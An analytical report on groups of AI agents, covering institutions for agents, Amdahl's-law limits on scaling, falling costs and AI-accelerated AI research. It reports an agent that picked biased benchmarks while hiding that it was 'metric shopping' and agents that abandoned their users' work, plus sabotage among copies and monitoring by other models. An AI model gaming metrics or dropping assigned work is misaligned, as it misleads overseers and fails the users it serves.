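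Training can also replace one failure with another. Agents that have learned to cooperate may follow a group that has gone wrong, but Anderson points out that agents that keep their own goals may fight harder when their instructions conflict.

People have the same weaknesses, and institutions partly make up for them. A trader with a reputation loses business by lying, a court can discount the word of an interested party without ignoring a lone witness, and a reviewer looks for errors that an author has missed. These institutions change what people gain by being honest or careful, though Anthropic notes that they don't make anyone a better judge of the truth. Agents mostly have nothing comparable. Reputation is especially difficult because anyone can copy an agent or give it a new purpose, and the agent may not remember its earlier dealings.

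Simple rules have worked in some experiments. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran an auction in which some bidders tried to deceive the others. The item went to the highest authorised bid whatever anyone said, so the deception gained them nothing. In another task, a program compared the agents' numbers and rejected a result that was off by 13.76. No agent had made this check on its own. Sebin and colleagues report that rewriting prompts to fix memory problems improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while changes to the system, such as adding a separate agent to summarise progress or a strict rule for when to stop, improved it by up to 53%.

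Copies of a model often share blind spots, so Anderson recommends that a monitor run a different model from the agents it checks, ideally one from a different family. A program that compares two numbers avoids this problem, but most of what agents tell one another is harder to check than a number.

Agents can also invent institutions that may not serve the people they work for. In several of the Mythos 5 runs with three programming languages, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep whichever version ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two conceded and abandoned the work their users had asked for.

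## Whether agents at scale are a jump in capability

Groups of agents have written a compiler and solved a famous problem about fluids, though they also overwrite one another's files and agree on wrong answers. Some people conclude from the successes that running millions of agents together would be a jump in what AI can do. They may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the agents would get more work done in the same time, that they would reach results no single agent could reach at any budget, or that they would speed up AI research itself.

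### What would count as a jump

Suppose the transport department wants to know about electric buses in 500 cities instead of one. A single agent could work through the cities in turn, or 500 agents could cover them all in an afternoon. To show that the team gets more work done, we only need to compare the time and cost each takes to produce work of the same quality.

It is much harder to show that a team can do something no single agent could do with any number of tokens. A fair test would keep raising the single agent's token budget until its score stopped improving, then check whether a team with the same total did better. Companies have rarely run this test on a large project. OpenAI's agents used 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would take one agent writing 100 tokens a second about 41 years. That is a strong reason to use a team when the answer is needed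 within a year, but it doesn't show that a single agent would fail.

The answer also depends on what counts as one agent. A harness could have a single copy of the model work in a thousand separate context windows in turn. This would be extremely slow, but in principle it could produce the same work as a thousand agents. Running many agents at once therefore only saves time, so when a team of copies beats one agent at any budget, the advantage must come from keeping separate lines of thought and combining them well.

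If AI research has sped up, models should be improving faster than before, by more than extra chips and staff can explain. More code or more experiments would not be enough evidence, because much of the extra output may have little value.

### Intelligence as a product of societies

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the most ambitious case for a jump, starting from history. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, not better individual brains, and they reject the familiar picture of one machine improving itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups got larger. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to do things that none of their members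 fully understood. The paper's example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy as a whole.

They see language models as the next step, because these models learned from the written record of all that cooperation. They expect an agent with a hard problem to split into copies, give each copy a part and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could start its own smaller society, which would dissolve after solving that part. They expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, with eight billion people eventually working with hundreds of billions of agents.

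Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, just as a city needs courts and markets as well as inhabitants. A courtroom works no matter who the judge is, because the role has clear rules, and agents could fill similar roles. Governments could also use AI systems to check other AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program.

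The argument is better at explaining why organisation matters than at predicting what a billion agents would add. It includes no measurements of agent societies. Its main evidence from AI is a study of conversation inside reasoning models by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. Evans and colleagues now write that this conversation "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. The steering experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because boosting a feature for surprise may have helped the models in other ways.

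The argument also uses history selectively. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) criticizes it as hollow because groups of people show collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Agents that gave wrong answers to match a majority have the same weakness. The earlier leaps also brought together people who had lived different lives, whereas copies of one model start with the same knowledge. Evans and colleagues can reply that they expect a mixture of people and many kinds of agent, but then much of the variety comes from the people, and their description does not cover a data centre full of copies.

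### A general network of specialised agents

Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Much thinking about safety assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single agent.

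A company can do things that none of its employees can do alone. Probably nobody at a bus manufacturer can design a battery, negotiate a contract and run the factory, but the company can do all three. Agents could similarly form automated firms or sell services to one another. If the connections between them became good enough, general intelligence could arise without any one developer having built it, and testing any single agent for safety would not reveal it.

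A network like this could handle more kinds of work than any of its members, but it might do no single task better than the best of them. Protocols such as A2A already provide some of the connections. Specialists are harder to find, because most agents run on a few general-purpose models, and Chen found that choosing the right model for each question could add only a few points. But agents also differ in what they can access. A manufacturer's agent can look up prices and stock that even the strongest model can't.

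### Copying, speed and shared knowledge

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a jump even without new institutions or specialists. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which the chips that trained a very capable model could then run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Fortune (2026) reports that he thought such AI might arrive within one or two years and could be the most serious threat to national security in a century.

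Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, considers what a company such as Google could do by copying AI workers. Once it had an AI engineer as good as its best human engineers, it could run a million copies for the price of the computing power. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and give it a thousand projects. A central AI manager, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they learned. Mega-Sundar could take in every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas Pichai has to rely on filtered reports. A successful firm could also copy itself, which human firms can't do, so good ways of organising would spread quickly.

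Patel is writing about AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that his account is roughly right. Epoch AI makes a more cautious version of the point about learning. It expects millions of digital workers to accumulate knowledge much faster than people if they can learn on the job and share what they learn.

Developers can already copy agents, but agents are still bad at sharing what they learn. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, the best system made only about a quarter of the improvement that experience could have brought. Patel also expects copies to work together with almost no miscommunication and no conflicts of interest, but in Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model often voted without hearing the deciding fact, and three copies with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another. Being copies was not enough to make the older models cooperate, but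 the newest model did much better on both tests, so Patel may turn out to be right about later models.

Patel also mentions a reason to keep some of the friction. Copies might one day exchange their internal states directly, but having to communicate in a limited number of tokens forces them to work out what matters.

### Do more copies solve harder problems?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) accepts that more agents can finish many problems sooner, but doubts that they can solve much harder ones. He finds that the measured gains from adding agents are far smaller than those assumed in forecasts of runaway AI progress, and that the two would differ by orders of magnitude if both trends continued to a billion agents. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without better ways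 to divide problems up.

The correlated errors described earlier are one reason to agree with him, since a million voters that share blind spots may be worth only two or three independent ones. Coordination also uses up some of what the extra agents contribute.

However, no experiment comes near a billion agents, and Naam admits that he has less data than he would like. His curves also can't account for better ways of organising agents that nobody had tried. Two months after his article, Lattimer and colleagues more than doubled a group's success on hard mathematics problems by reorganising its agents. Extra computation may explain part of the gain, but the result still suggests that it is more useful to ask what job the thousandth agent does than how much it adds.

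A stronger model can also make a team unnecessary. On web questions, ScaleMAS helped a small model far more than it helped Claude 5 Sonnet. But stronger models can also work better in teams. DeepSeek V4 Pro benefited from subagents, while the smaller Ling-3-Flash at first did not. A new model may well outperform last year's team on its own and do even better in a team.

The evidence that teams of agents can do things no single agent could is suggestive at best. Teams have solved problems that no single agent is known to have solved, but we don't know whether one agent could solve them with the same number of tokens, good notes and enough time.

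### Amdahl's law

The claim that agents get more work done in the same time is easier to analyse, because computer engineers faced the same question when they began to connect processors. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* traces the usual answer to a short paper Gene Amdahl presented in 1967.

Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours. Agents can divide 950 of those hours among themselves, but in the other 50 each step depends on the one before. A thousand agents would finish the divisible part in 0.95 hours and still need 50 hours for the rest. They would complete the job in 50.95 hours, about 19.6 times as fast as one agent. Even an unlimited number of agents could make it only 20 times as fast.

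In general, if agents can divide a share p of the work and there are n of them, the speed-up is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n),

which never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of the work agents can divide | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

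If a team of a thousand agents finds a way to divide 99% of the job instead of 95%, it becomes more than four times as fast. Adding a million agents instead would make it about 2% faster. This is why the Fermat project needed its graph of statements and Carlini's compiler team needed GCC as a reference. The graph and GCC each let agents work in parallel on something they had been unable to divide.

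The formula also assumes that coordination costs nothing. Suppose the orchestrator needs six minutes to deal with each agent's report, and the rest of the team has to wait while it does so. The total time in hours is then

T = 50 + 950 ÷ n + 0.1n.

The best size is now about 97 agents, which finish in 69.5 hours, 14.4 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents need 151 hours, because the orchestrator spends 100 of them on reports. Ten thousand agents need 1,050 hours and are slower than one agent.

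A hierarchy avoids most of this. If every orchestrator handles only ten reports, each level takes an hour, and a thousand agents need three levels. The job then takes about 54 hours, which is 18.5 times as fast. But each finding has to pass through three rounds of summaries to reach the top, and these can easily drop details such as which city signed a maintenance contract.

Amdahl's law applies to one job of a fixed size. A thousand agents working on a thousand independent jobs can do nearly a thousand times as much work as one agent. So the claim that more agents do more work is well supported for the 500 cities, but much weaker for long chains of steps like those in Minecraft, where teams did worse than a single agent.

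Faster models help with both kinds of work, because they also shorten the steps that have to happen in order. But they shorten only the thinking. If the transport department wants to know whether a new battery survives a winter, it has to wait for the winter. Amodei allows for such limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That would be an enormous change, but it is a tenfold speedup from a country of millions of geniuses. The formula gives about the same speedup if a tenth of the work cannot go any faster.

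### Cheaper agents and scarce chips

Agents are getting cheaper so quickly that the cost of a large team may soon matter less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

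The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and less than fivefold a year two years later. If the 13-fold average applied to whole projects, Carlini's $20,000 compiler would cost about $1,500 after one year and $120 after two. The average may not apply, because a project also needs retries, tests and often a person's approval, and benchmark scores don't include those costs.

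The world's capacity to run agents is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects the new data centres to support more agents than the United States has workers. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) puts the upper estimate at nearly two billion agents, assuming they run on cheap models.

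That assumption matters a great deal for the argument about a country of geniuses. Prices fall for abilities that models already have, so something like last year's agent quickly becomes abundant. The strongest current model remains expensive, and every chip running a copy of it can't be used for something else. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that if millions of AI researchers occupy the cluster that trained them, no room is left to train their successor. It suggests that AI companies are more likely to use around 60% of their computing power to serve customers. Even if each answer becomes much cheaper, adding new chips and the electricity to run them takes time.

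Amdahl's law also limits how much falling prices can speed up a job. A customer whose budget grew fourfold in a year, while prices fell 13-fold, could afford 52 times as many agents of the same quality. On the job that is 95% divisible, going from 1,000 agents to 52,000 raises the speed-up from 19.6 to just under 20. For that customer, the main benefit of lower prices is that the first hundred agents cost much less.

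### How far agents speed up AI research

In AI research, people still do much of the work that can't be divided. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If agents took over this work too, AI would improve itself without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argued that AI had already automated a major part of AI research, because it increasingly writes the tests and checks the code as well.

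The best evidence of how this affects the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and AI use. They found that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

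*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in model improvement. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

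A doubling of the pace would be a large effect, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers. Estimates from the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers. Kinniment and colleagues warned two weeks later that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

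Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that large numbers of agents caused the acceleration, because METR measured the effect of AI as a whole. Most of the benefit might come from giving each researcher a few very good agents, in which case a thousand more would add little. Figures from OpenAI support this possibility. Naam reports that the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only about 60%. If the tokens were the only cause, each doubling of tokens added about 7% more experiments. The comparison is rough, because the extra tokens may have improved the experiments or gone into other work, and experiments also need chips.

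Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the research idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. These early results involve only one technique, and the agents might have done better on another.

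A gap like this can hold back the whole process. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out that even speeding up the parts that suit AI a hundredfold may do little if other parts stay slow. By Amdahl's formula, speeding up half of the work a hundredfold makes the whole 1.98 times as fast, which happens to be close to METR's estimate. Speeding up nine tenths by the same factor would make it 9.2 times as fast. Small further steps in automation could therefore bring large gains, if the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

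The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects agents to take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people keep the ill-defined work between the tasks. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code but releases have sped up only moderately. A similar limit comes up in a discussion of Thomas Kwa's post on Anthropic's code output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and can't speed up the other half, making coding instantaneous would at most double the amount of code they can use. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will end up with similar ideas, so that each becomes more productive while the field slows down. He thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because this helps them stay in control.

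METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

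Acceleration can still fade. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) analyses whether better software could sustain it without more chips. If AI does all the research, and doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles the software's efficiency, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of improvement takes less time than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, the rounds get longer. Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. This doesn't contradict METR, since a company can double its pace once without starting a runaway process.

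Forecasters usually ask how quickly research effort grows, but Epoch AI added in July 2026 that progress also depends on how much of that effort a field can use at once. Although copying agents increases the effort immediately, learning to divide the research among them may take much longer. Eth and Davidson write that the agents would still be limited by the computing power for experiments and the time it takes to train each new model. If a training run takes three months, a thousand agents that design it in a day will still have to wait three months to find out whether it worked.
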